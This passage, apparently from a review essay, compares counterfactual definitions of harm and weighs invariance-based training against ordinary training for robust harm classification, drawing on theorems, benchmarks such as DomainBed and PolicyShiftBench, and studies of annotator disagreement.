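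Richens and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge is unlikely in complex settings and suggest penalising an upper bound on the harm instead. In the example, the share of patients who die on a treatment but would have recovered without it can't exceed the share who die on it. The upper bound is therefore 20% for both treatments, which makes the agent cautious about both but doesn't help it choose between them. Better data of the usual kind may not help either. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, such data determine the expected loss only when the loss is a sum of separate terms for each potential outcome, and a penalty on harm is not such a sum.

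### Rival definitions of harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, think the simple comparison with a default action is the wrong test. In one of their examples, a military drone bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have attacked it and killed everyone there. The refugees are no worse off than they would have been without the bombing, but the drone clearly harmed them. On the definition that Beckers and colleagues propose, an action harms a person if

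- the outcome is worse for the person than a default level of utility, and
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

Their test of causation allows some facts to be held as they actually were. The rebels killed no one, and if that is held fixed, the refugees would have survived without the bombing, so by this test the bombing caused their deaths. Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by measuring harm only along selected causal paths, leaving out the bombing's effect on the rebels. Beckers and colleagues object that without a principled way to choose the paths, a modeller can pick whichever ones give the result they want.

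The two definitions also give different figures for the two treatments. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, calculate that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%, instead of 0% and 10%. They compare each treatment with every alternative. Of every 100 patients given treatment 1, 20 die, and treatment 2 would have cured 16 of them. For treatment 2, they count everyone it kills as harmed, including patients who would have died of the disease anyway. Richens and colleagues reply that when a drug works less well than another for some patients, doctors call it less effective for them, not harmful.

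Much of the dispute is about defaults. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor's action counts as harmless because it matches the default. Beckers and colleagues consider this a flaw. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a baseline, and that to find out whether the drug hurt the patient, one should compare it with no treatment.

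A default level of utility causes difficulties too, as Richens and colleagues show with another example. Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs. Eve then robs Bob, which she wouldn't have dared to do if he had been holding a club. The robbery counts as harm only if the default is higher than Bob's utility afterwards. But then Alice also harmed Bob by keeping her clubs, when most people would say she merely failed to benefit him.

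Neither definition supplies the default. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a customer who leaves no tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, this harms the waiter, but in European countries where nobody expects a tip it does not. The causal structure is the same in both places, and the utilities can be too, so only the default differs. A system that had learned exactly how tips affect waiters would still need someone to tell it the local default. It could misjudge harm in a new country even if every mechanism it had learned still held.

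Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, raise a different problem, which appears when there are more than two options. They invented three options for treating tuberculosis (TB), with these results:

| Outcome, from worst to best | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| TB that resists strong antibiotics | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
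| TB that resists weak antibiotics | 0 | 0 | 5/6 |
| Latent TB | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cure with side effects | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Cure without side effects | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, but at least two-thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment. A doctor who switches whenever a new option helps at least as many patients as it harms will go from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which harm most patients compared with doing nothing.

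This rule counts how many people are worse off but ignores how much each one loses, whereas the formula of Richens and colleagues includes the size of the loss. With a fixed default, their penalised utility also gives each option a single score, so its rankings can't form a cycle. But the ranking still depends on which option is the default. If the six outcomes are worth 1 to 6 points, all three options average 3.5, and whichever one is the default gets the highest penalised utility.

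Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful if it lowers average utility compared with the standard of care. By this measure, neither treatment in the original example is harmful, and the two are equally good. A patient who doesn't know whether they are allergic might agree, because their chance of recovery is 80% either way. Compared with treatment 1, treatment 2 saves 10 more people who would have died of the disease but kills 10 who would have lived. The case for a counterfactual objective depends on the view that this exchange makes treatment 2 worse.

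### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must know if it can cope with distribution shifts. They consider a large class of shifts, each of which sets or transforms variables without regard to the values of the others, and random mixtures of these shifts. Suppose an agent is told which shift has occurred and always makes the best possible decision. For almost all decision tasks that meet their conditions, one can reconstruct the causal relations and probabilities of all the variables that affect the agent's utility from its decisions. If its decisions are only nearly optimal, one can still reconstruct an approximate causal model, whose error is proportional to the agent's shortfall in expected utility when that shortfall is small.

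The proof uses the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose 20% of a forum's comments are harmful, and a shift replaces some share of the comments with harmful ones. An agent that must label a comment without reading it should switch from "harmless" to "harmful" when that share passes 37.5%, because more than half of all comments are then harmful. Anyone who sees it switch at 37.5% can work out the original 20%. Similar experiments on the other variables reveal the rest of the model.

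The theorem does not support training for invariance, because an invariant predictor is not robust in the theorem's sense. Richens and Everitt measure an agent against the best possible decision in each environment. To meet that standard, the agent has to know how the unstable cues behave after each shift, not just ignore them. In the friendly forum, for example, an agent that knows the mention is usually wrong can predict the opposite of what it suggests and be right 90% of the time, while the content-only model is right 75% of the time.

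The theorem also doesn't support any particular training method. It applies to every sufficiently robust agent, however it was trained, so ordinary training on very varied data could produce one, and training for invariance could fail to. Richens and Everitt point out that rewarding an agent across many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model but doesn't ensure that it will. If the training data don't identify the model, the agent can't learn it. They see the result as a justification for causal representation learning, but it justifies the goal of learning a causal model more than any particular way of doing so.

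The condition is also very strong, because the agent must cope with shifts in every variable that affects its utility, including those it can't observe. A moderation system that works well on a dozen forums falls far short of that. Coping with fewer shifts may still reveal some causal relations, but not the complete causal model.

An agent's behaviour in just one environment reveals much less. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this with a medical AI that has learned exactly how well two treatments work. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. In one causal model consistent with everything the AI has learned, the first treatment succeeds for 20% of these patients and the second for 80%. In another, the figures are 80% and 40%. An observer who has seen only the AI's behaviour in training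 can't tell which model it relies on, and so can't predict its choice. Bellot and colleagues also prove that such an observer can at best bound how much harm the AI expects its actions to cause.

The original theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the outcome by changing the environment, such as labelling comments. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to tasks in which the decision does affect the outcome this way, such as treating patients or deleting files. *General agents contain world models* (2025) studies agents that adapt to new goals instead of new environments.

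Even an agent with the causal model in these theorems might be unable to measure harm. Richens and Everitt's theorem recovers a causal Bayesian network, which gives the probability of each outcome under each intervention. If the network's only variables are treatment and recovery, the north and south hospitals have the same network, although a different treatment does the harm in each. To tell the hospitals apart, the network would also have to include what makes some patients allergic and others able to survive untreated.

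## The case that ordinary training does as well

Researchers who favour ordinary training doubt that shifts as severe as the one in the friendly forum are common. Most new forums resemble some forum in the training data, so a cue that worked before will probably still work, though a little less well.

Many cues that don't cause harm remain useful for predicting it. If an abusive username predicts harm well on every site, but better on some than on others, invariant risk minimization (IRM) will discard it and lose accuracy on every site.

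Broad data can also weaken a misleading correlation, as happens when the friendly forum is added to the training data. This only requires enough such forums to make the mention less reliable on average than the threat, and nobody has to define an environment or set a penalty.

If these arguments are right, invariance training has drawbacks and protects against a kind of distribution shift that seldom happens. Whether they are right depends on what shifts look like in practice.

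### When the two methods should agree

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compares how many examples each method needs and which predictor each approaches as the data grow. The results depend on how the environments differ.

Suppose they differ only by an input shift, so that a comment with given features is equally likely to be harmful everywhere. The best predictor that uses all the features is then already the best one in every environment. It satisfies IRM's constraint, so IRM has nothing to remove, and both methods approach the same predictor. For ordinary training to get within ν of the lowest possible error, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

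(8L²/ν²) · log(2|H|/δ)

examples, where L is a limit on the loss from one example and |H| is the number of models that training chooses between. IRM needs almost the same number, unless checking its constraint takes more. That check needs a number of examples that grows as 1/ε², where ε is the violation of the constraint that the developer tolerates. Ahuja and colleagues find no clear winner in this case.

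Ordinary training and IRM give different results when a spurious feature is an effect of the label or shares a hidden cause with it. As it gets more data of the same kind, ordinary training then approaches a predictor that uses the spurious feature. IRM comes within a distance proportional to √ε of the right predictor. By these bounds, halving that distance means cutting ε to a quarter, which takes sixteen times as many examples. The guarantee covers linear and polynomial models, and it requires more training environments as the number of features grows.

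Ahuja and colleagues tested this on four versions of the coloured digits. In one, colour correlated with the label only because of how they selected the images, and neither IRM nor ordinary training was clearly better. In the other three, colour depended on the label, on a hidden common cause, or on both. IRM did much better on these three, and ordinary training did badly however much data they used.

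They also point out that datasets labelled by people may contain no effects of the label, since the person looks at the image before choosing the label. The same could be true of a moderator who judges each comment on its words alone. A powerful enough model with enough data could then learn the moderator's rule by ordinary training. But in the forum example, the mention carries information about the verdict that the threat doesn't. If the threat is all that matters in the comment itself, something outside the text must link the mention to the verdict, such as what the moderator knows about the person posting. The choice between the methods therefore depends partly on how much of the basis for a verdict is in the text.

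### DomainBed

Papers proposing new methods had often reported gains over ordinary training, but they used different datasets, networks and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared the methods under the same conditions. Its testbed, DomainBed, first released in 2020, contains seven image datasets and fourteen algorithms, including ordinary training, IRM and V-REx. Two of the datasets consist of handwritten digits, coloured in one and rotated in the other. The other five contain more realistic variation, such as the same kinds of objects in photographs and sketches, or wild animals photographed in different places.

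For each dataset, they hid one environment, trained on the rest and tested on the hidden one. Each algorithm got 20 random combinations of settings for each hidden environment, and they repeated the whole study three times, training 58,000 models in all. They chose among the 20 combinations in three ways:

- by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments
- by leaving out one training environment at a time and measuring accuracy on it
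- by accuracy on data from the test environment, which they do not regard as a valid way to run a benchmark

The table gives the average accuracy over the seven datasets. CORAL, which had the highest average, matches the means and covariances of the learned features across environments.

| Method | Chosen on training environments | Chosen on left-out environments | Chosen on the test environment |
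|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 65.6% | 60.6% | 68.2% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point. CORAL is an exception in their results, leading by 1.8 points when they chose settings on left-out environments, but they report that no improvement was statistically significant. IRM and V-REx trailed ordinary training on average under all three selection methods.

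Better engineering mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Using a 50-layer network instead of an 18-layer one raised the accuracy of ordinary training by 3.7 points. Some earlier papers had used the smaller network, which may partly explain why ordinary training did so well against their published results.

There are two reasons to expect a near-tie. Most of the algorithms have a setting that turns them into ordinary training, such as a penalty of zero, so a search over settings can always select it. The datasets also left little room for invariance to help. In the first version of the paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that the relation between image and label changes across environments only in the coloured digits dataset. In the other six, the images change, but the same kind of object keeps the same label. That is close to the case in which Ahuja and colleagues expect the two methods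 to agree.

So DomainBed is good evidence that invariance training adds little on the image problems researchers had been using to promote it, but it does little to show that the training fails against shortcuts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also question those problems, remarking that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would do best to collect a few labelled cartoons.

### Later benchmarks and pretrained models

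The pattern held in tests on more natural shifts and on text, which *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reviews. IRM showed no consistent advantage over ordinary training on WILDS, a 2021 collection of shifts that arose in real use, some of them in text. WILDS includes CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity. Another 2021 study tested IRM on judging whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of writing, and more when the researchers built environments that differed in a known bias. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) lists several other benchmarks in which ordinary training or a simple variant of it was competitive.

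Scores have risen a great deal, mostly with larger pretrained models. On DomainNet, the dataset where IRM fell furthest behind ordinary training in DomainBed, ordinary training scored 40.9%. HyperAI's *Domain Generalization On Domainnet*, a copied leaderboard, lists top scores of about 65% from systems built on CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions from the web. This isn't a controlled comparison, and the entries also differ in their training methods, so the 25-point gain can't all be attributed to pretraining. But no algorithm in DomainBed improved on ordinary training by nearly that much.

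Robustness may thus come from pretraining rather than from learning invariant mechanisms. Broad pretraining may teach features general enough to work in new environments. Qiao and Low cite studies suggesting that even ordinary training on a single task may learn good enough features. Another possibility is that the model saw the test environment during pretraining. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) warns that web-scale datasets cover so many styles that they may include the ones in the test. For example, a model that has seen millions of sketches isn't facing a new environment when it is tested on another sketch.

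*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends self-supervised pretraining, which uses no human labels, and testing each model in several environments. This would give a fairer measurement, but a developer may not care why a model handles sketches well, as long as it does. The reason matters more for harm judgements, because the model will meet some content that doesn't exist yet, such as new coded insults, and so can't be in any collection of web pages it was trained on.

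Predictors fitted on fixed pretrained features may still exploit spurious correlations, as *GRIT* (2025) notes. Ordinary training has an impressive record, but without a good theory of when it will hold up, nobody can say with much confidence how far that record extends. *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* tested a well-known theory of how error grows when the data change on many models and three datasets, and found that it didn't tightly explain the models' performance. Other measures predicted performance better but had no theory behind them.

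### Could the benchmarks have rewarded invariance?

Defenders of invariance reply that most benchmarks don't test for the problem it is meant to solve. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the test data in many popular benchmarks contain no harmful change in a spurious correlation. They look for a sign of this called accuracy on the line, a pattern in which models that are more accurate on data like the training data are also more accurate on the shifted data.

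The forums show why this pattern matters. The mention-following model beats the content-only model both in training and in a test forum where the mention is right 80% of the time. The content-only model wins in the friendly forum, so only a test like that one can show a benefit from dropping the mention. Salaudeen and colleagues prove that a strong positive relation between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy on the test distribution should not appear when a test properly exposes reliance on spurious features. They find such a relation in most of the leading benchmarks they examine.

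Other work supports the diagnosis. *Spawrious* (2023) observes that the datasets in DomainBed, apart from the coloured digits, don't have explicit spurious correlations. In a satellite-image dataset from WILDS, the test images come from later years, but they don't reverse the correlations in the training images. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compares how well question-answering test sets reveal models' reliance on known shortcuts. Some supposedly shifted test sets revealed less of this reliance than data similar to the training data, partly because the same shortcuts still worked in the shifted sets.

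Even the builders of newer benchmarks disagree about what to aim for. *NICO++* (2023) measures how much the inputs shift in several image datasets, and how much the relation between image and label shifts. It presents its own low score for shift in that relation as a strength. This is a strength in a test of whether models cope with unfamiliar images, but IRM has least to add on benchmarks where the relation between image and label changes little.

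The reply shows that a tie on these benchmarks doesn't count against invariance where correlations reverse, but it leaves open whether such reversals are common. If a benchmark fairly sampled the shifts that systems encounter in use, the absence of reversals would count in favour of ordinary training. The existing benchmarks aren't fair samples, because researchers assembled them from whatever image collections were convenient.

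In a second paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for reversals hidden inside widely used benchmarks. They found groups of examples, similar in meaning, on which accuracy on the line breaks down. A search for failures will usually turn up some, so this doesn't by itself show how much harm shortcuts do, but the similarity within each group makes chance a less likely explanation. It also suggests that a moderation model with a good average could be failing one community while improving everywhere else.

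### What happens when correlations do reverse

Grunenwald and colleagues ran the experiment that the defenders ask for. They used three text tasks: predicting whether readers found a book review helpful, what a news article was about, and whether a plot description came from a thriller or a romance. In each task they created a shortcut in three ways, making it depend on the label, on a hidden common cause, or on which examples they selected. The shortcut helped predict the label in both training environments, though to different degrees, and its correlation with the label was reversed in the test data. Ordinary training and IRM were each used to train only the last layer on top of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. The table gives test accuracy for ordinary training, then for IRM.

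| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| A hidden common cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM beat ordinary training in all nine comparisons on shifted data, by 7 to 58 points, but scored 2 to 12 points lower on data like the training data. Pretraining had not protected the classifier from the shift, since ordinary training scored far below chance on two of the tasks with only two possible labels.

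The shortcuts in this experiment are artificial, so Grunenwald and colleagues also tried more natural ones. Gender predicts profession in a collection of real biographies, but the researchers controlled the strength of that correlation. They resampled the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the relation in the test. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43% for ordinary training and 79% for IRM.

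The results were more mixed for film reviews with actors' names added. In training, the name Morgan Freeman was associated with praise and Adam Sandler with criticism. With a strong penalty, IRM beat ordinary training by 67.1% to 57.4% on reviews with a misleading name, but lost by 71.6% to 75.9% on unaltered reviews. If a test contained only these two kinds of review, IRM would do better overall once about 31% of them had a misleading name, so a developer choosing between the methods would need to estimate how often the shortcut will mislead. A weaker penalty gave IRM a tiny lead on the whole test, 74.5% to 73.9%, but left it more dependent on the names.

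In medicine, too, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that special methods beat ordinary training by a significant margin only when the researchers had added an extremely strong spurious correlation. When that correlation was reversed, ordinary training did worse than chance. The special methods did better, but still much worse than ordinary training on data without the added correlation.

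The kind of shortcut matters as well as its strength. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that methods like IRM work well when the spurious signal is simple and shifts strongly, as in the coloured digits, and do worse when it is subtle and spread over many features. The paper also finds that more data can shrink the benefit. On its version of the coloured digits, IRM led ordinary training by 72% to 69% with 500 examples, and by 91% to 90% with 2,000. Colour was evidently a much weaker shortcut here than in the original task, where ordinary training still failed with more data. A moderation model's shortcuts are probably a mixture of simple ones, such as a list of identity terms, and more complex ones, such as the style of a particular forum.

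### Noise, variety and the choice of settings

Another defence of invariance concerns wrong labels, which are likely in harm datasets because annotators disagree. Qiao and Low studied models with far more parameters than training examples. Such a model can fit any labels by learning a rule and memorising the exceptions. Training tends to find the solution with the smallest weights, and each memorised exception makes the weights larger.

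Take 1,000 comments, a content rule that is always right, and a spurious cue that is right 90% of the time. With clean labels, the content rule has no exceptions and the cue has 100. Now reverse a quarter of the labels at random. The content rule has 250 exceptions and the cue has 300, so the content rule's advantage has halved. In general the advantage is

n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)

exceptions, where n is the number of examples, γ is how often the cue matches the true label, and η is the share of labels reversed. If the content rule is more complicated than the cue, and so needs larger weights to begin with, the smaller advantage may no longer be enough to make up for that. Noise thus pushes ordinary training towards shortcuts, even when the noise has nothing to do with them.

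Qiao and Low show that label noise makes ordinary training rely more on spurious correlations, and that the invariance methods IRM and V-REx are less affected. This robustness helped in synthetic tests. But when Qiao and Low added label noise to real benchmark datasets, they found no clear evidence that invariance methods did better than ordinary training. They suspect that spurious correlations do less damage in practice than in theory.

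Simpler changes to ordinary training can also make it more robust. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that, on satellite images, label noise could reverse the usual pattern, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse on shifted data. This happened when the models fitted the noisy labels completely, and stopping training before they memorised the errors restored the usual pattern. The learning rate may matter too, according to *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), but that study covers cases where the stable features predict the training labels perfectly, which is rarely true of harm.

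Defenders of IRM also say that it is often trained on environments that are too similar. Grunenwald and colleagues found that small differences between environments were often enough for IRM to start discarding the shortcut, and larger differences tended to help more.

But ordinary training can also benefit from more varied training environments. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, varied how much the two training environments differed in the coloured-digit task. Colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in the first environment. When they lowered that rate in the second environment from 80% to 50%, test accuracy rose from 28% to 50% for ordinary training and from 15% to 57% for IRM. IRM therefore did worse than ordinary training when the environments were similar and better when they differed more.

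Zheng and Teng credit the greater shift between environments, but the drop in colour's average reliability, from 85% to 70% when the second figure was lowered, could also explain the result. Ordinary training uses only the pooled data, which would have been the same if colour had been 70% reliable in both environments. IRM could not have identified the shortcut from two identical environments. Ordinary training therefore needs enough counterexamples to the shortcut, whereas IRM needs environments in which the shortcut's reliability differs.

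Choosing settings is a harder problem for IRM. On the coloured digits in DomainBed, with each of the three environments used in turn as the test, IRM beat ordinary training by 67.7% to 57.8% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings on test data. When they chose on held-out training data, its lead was half a point. In the forum example, choosing by accuracy alone would reject the model that IRM was meant to find, because the mention-following model is more accurate on held-out comments from A and B. Leaving out one forum at a time doesn't help, because following the mention is also more accurate in whichever forum is left out.

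Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a method incomplete if it has no rule of its own for choosing settings. One such rule could favour models whose errors are equal across environments, but that assumes the stable features are worth the lost accuracy, which is the point in dispute. Better selection also wouldn't have changed the result on the other datasets. Ordinary training averages 70.5% accuracy on the six datasets other than the coloured digits when settings are chosen on the test environment, against 68.4% for V-REx and 66.7% for IRM. Much of the difference comes from DomainNet.

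### Does scale cure causal confusion?

Some alignment researchers argue that broad data can't make a model robust to distribution shift, even with the vast amount of text large models now learn from, because ordinary training leaves a model confused about what causes what whenever a relevant cause is missing from its inputs. *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence*, a reply to them, quotes the core of their argument, which is about shorts, ice cream and sun.

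Suppose people wearing shorts buy ice cream 80% of the time in sunshine and 20% of the time under cloud, and a model sees their clothes but not the weather. In a sunny town, where the sun is out for 90% of these people, 74% of them buy ice cream. In a cloudy town, where it is out for 10%, only 26% do. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both towns learns the average, 50%, which is off by 24 percentage points in each. More data from the same two towns won't fix this, even if the model is used in one of them.

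The argument is sound as long as the weather stays hidden, but a larger model that reads more context may be able to infer it. In the same way, a model trained on forums A and B and the friendly forum could rely on the mention in the first two and reverse it in the third, if it could tell which forum a comment came from. It would be right 87% of the time on average, against 75% for the content-only model. This is the best case for training on broad data, and any invariance penalty would rule out such a solution. In a fourth forum, however, the model would have to guess which of the first three the new one resembled.

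Confusion about causes does more damage when a model acts than when it only predicts. Wearing shorts may help predict who will buy ice cream, but handing out shorts won't increase ice cream sales. Likewise, the coding agent's rule that files outside "production" are safe to delete could be nearly perfect when people have chosen where to put the files. But if the agent moves a needed file out of that folder to tidy up, its own action makes the rule fail. An agent trained on records of other people's choices may never have seen such a case.

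A language model learns from more than correlations. Its training text includes explanations of why people keep backups and what happens when someone deletes the wrong file, and people also learn a good deal about causes from reading. Further training on the results of the model's own actions could correct some of the remaining errors.

There is little direct evidence on whether scale reduces reliance on shortcuts. According to readers' comments on a post by the company Player2, the company found that causal confusion falls as networks get deeper and training data grow, but one reader asks how it defined its causality score. The clearest evidence that shortcuts persist comes from experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues on DistilBERT, which is tiny by current standards, and they trained only its final layer. They leave fully fine-tuned language models and naturally occurring environments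 to future work.

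## The case that social harm has no fixed mechanism

Social harm may have no fixed rule for either ordinary training or invariance training to learn. People disagree about what is harmful, and their standards change. People who post content also adapt to the systems that judge them. Some of the categories involved, such as race and sex, may not be separate causes of anything.

These doubts are a bigger problem for invariance training than for ordinary training. The worst-case guarantee for causal predictors fails if the link from features to label changes. Ordinary training has no such guarantee, and it can do well as long as new cases mostly resemble old ones.

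### Labels record what people think

A label in a harm dataset records what somebody thought of a text. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 social media posts. Five posts were racist towards Black people, five contained swearwords, and five were in African American English, which people and classifiers often mistake for offensive language. The raters also answered questions about their politics and beliefs. The table shows how strongly some of their answers correlated with how offensive they found the posts. A dash means no significant correlation.

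| Rater's attitude | Racist posts | Posts with swearwords | Posts in African American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | – | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 0.17 | – |
| Traditional values | −0.21 | 0.25 | – |

A correlation of −0.51 means that racist beliefs account for about a quarter of the variation in people's average ratings of the racist posts. Race mattered less, with average ratings of 3.85 out of 5 from Black raters and 3.59 from white raters. Conservatives were more lenient than liberals about racist posts but stricter about swearing, so adjusting for each rater's overall harshness would not make the two groups' ratings agree.

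In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, six to a post, which is closer to how developers build datasets. Raters with more racist beliefs again found racist posts less offensive, and this time conservatives found posts in African American English more offensive. Sap and colleagues then compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API. For racist posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who held more racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people who held fewer. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, but it suggests that a classifier can learn one group's view of harm.

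For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, on 4,554 English comments. Raters from different regions disagreed most about comments that mention a religion, a gender or a sexual orientation. For example, one comment blamed feminism for the existence of transgender athletes and students. A majority of raters found it offensive in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries, but not in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa or the two Asian regions.

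A region's verdict could rest on only three people, though, so chance explains some of these splits. Agreement was also low within regions, ranging from 0.09 to 0.14 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Between each region and the others, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.11. Davani and colleagues had chosen many of the comments because earlier raters disagreed about them, which would lower both figures. But the two ranges are close, so a rater's region is a weak predictor of how they will judge a particular comment.

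*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) reports a similar result from an analysis of eight datasets, including that one. In six of them, a rater's cultural background improved predictions of their ratings even after controlling for demographic traits such as age and gender. On average, however, cultural background explained only about 5% of the differences between raters.

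Some disagreements are sharp even though that average is small. Saakyan and colleagues divided raters into four broad cultural groups and looked for items that only one group would call unsafe. One comment expressed disgust at the Catholic Church. All five raters from a group with more traditional values found it harmful, and none of the eight from a more secular group did. From these ratings alone, their method gives a 98% probability that most people in the first group would call the comment unsafe and most in the second would not.

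By this method, roughly 10% of items in most of the datasets were culturally sensitive. But an item counted as sensitive if the probability was above 50%, which takes little evidence. Two votes out of three in one group and one out of five in another are enough for a probability of 61%. With a threshold of 70%, the share of sensitive items falls to about 3%.

One reply is that people disagree about borderline harms but agree about many of the clear ones. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 Americans rate the same 150 requests to an AI system on a scale from 0 to 100. The content of the requests explained 27% of the variance in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2%, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Ratings rose most for immediate and tangible dangers, such as harm to children, self-harm and crime. Li and colleagues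 deliberately included many borderline requests, so agreement on ordinary ones is probably higher. Agreement across countries may be lower.

Raters can also agree about kinds of harm while disagreeing about individual cases. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, four raters ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. But when raters judged whether individual responses were harmful or safe, their agreement averaged only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

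*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement between annotators. Their values may clash, they may carry out the task wrongly (for instance, by judging the request instead of the response), or the instructions may not cover the case. Clearer instructions could fix the last two without anyone changing their view of harm.

The remaining disagreement doesn't rule out a stable mechanism either, because the rater may be a cause of the label that the model leaves out. Suppose 90% of one group and 30% of another find a joke harmful. If a company hires equal numbers from each, 60% of its raters will call the joke harmful. If it later hires four-fifths of its raters from the second group, only 42% will. The majority verdict flips although nobody has changed their mind, and a model that takes both the text and the rater as inputs could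 predict the labels correctly before and after the change in hiring.

Li and colleagues found some support for modelling raters individually. When they gave the language model GPT-4.1 a person's own ratings of 100 requests, its predictions of that person's other ratings were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 when they gave it average ratings instead. Modelling individuals makes disagreement more predictable, but it doesn't settle whose verdict a moderation system should enforce.

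### The rules change

Even if everyone agreed today on what counts as harmful, they might apply a different rule tomorrow or on another website, which would be a mechanism shift. For example, a medical site may allow a picture that a children's site has to block.

In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) test whether image classifiers can follow such changes. Their benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, has 2,000 cases built from 265 images. It includes 28 policies, each covering one of seven kinds of risk in a setting such as family content, journalism or medical education. Each case pairs an image with seven policies, one for each kind of risk, and the right answer is "unsafe" if any policy forbids the image. Of the 265 images, 262 are safe in some cases and unsafe in others.

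The benchmark's main measure, the policy shift score, uses pairs of cases that have the same image but different policies, so that the correct answer reverses. A model gets credit only if it answers both cases correctly. A model that ignores the policy gives the same answer twice, so it scores zero however well it interprets the image. The table gives results for some of the models, averaged over the benchmark's two halves.

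| Model | Accuracy | Policy shift score |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a safety classifier | 52.2% | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model | 52.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a larger version | 62.1% | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2% | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1 |

People got 89% of the answers right. The dedicated safety classifier did barely better than chance, perhaps because it had learned what unsafe pictures usually look like and applied that under every policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness. Piao and colleagues labelled one set of images under five policies, from one that permits everything to one that forbids pictures of people kissing. The share labelled unsafe ranged from 0% to 59%, and classifiers trained on a single policy did much worse on others.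 They deliberately made the two extreme policies counterintuitive, so real websites' policies would rarely differ as much.

Invariance training could make this problem worse. Suppose a developer adds the war-game forum to forums A and B, and that threats match its moderators' labels only 50% of the time because most threats there are banter. The best classifier based on threats now differs between forums, so IRM would discard threats as a spurious feature. It would already have discarded mentions of the minority group, so it would have no cues left. It would lose a rule that works in two of the three forums because it cannot represent a rule that depends on the forum.

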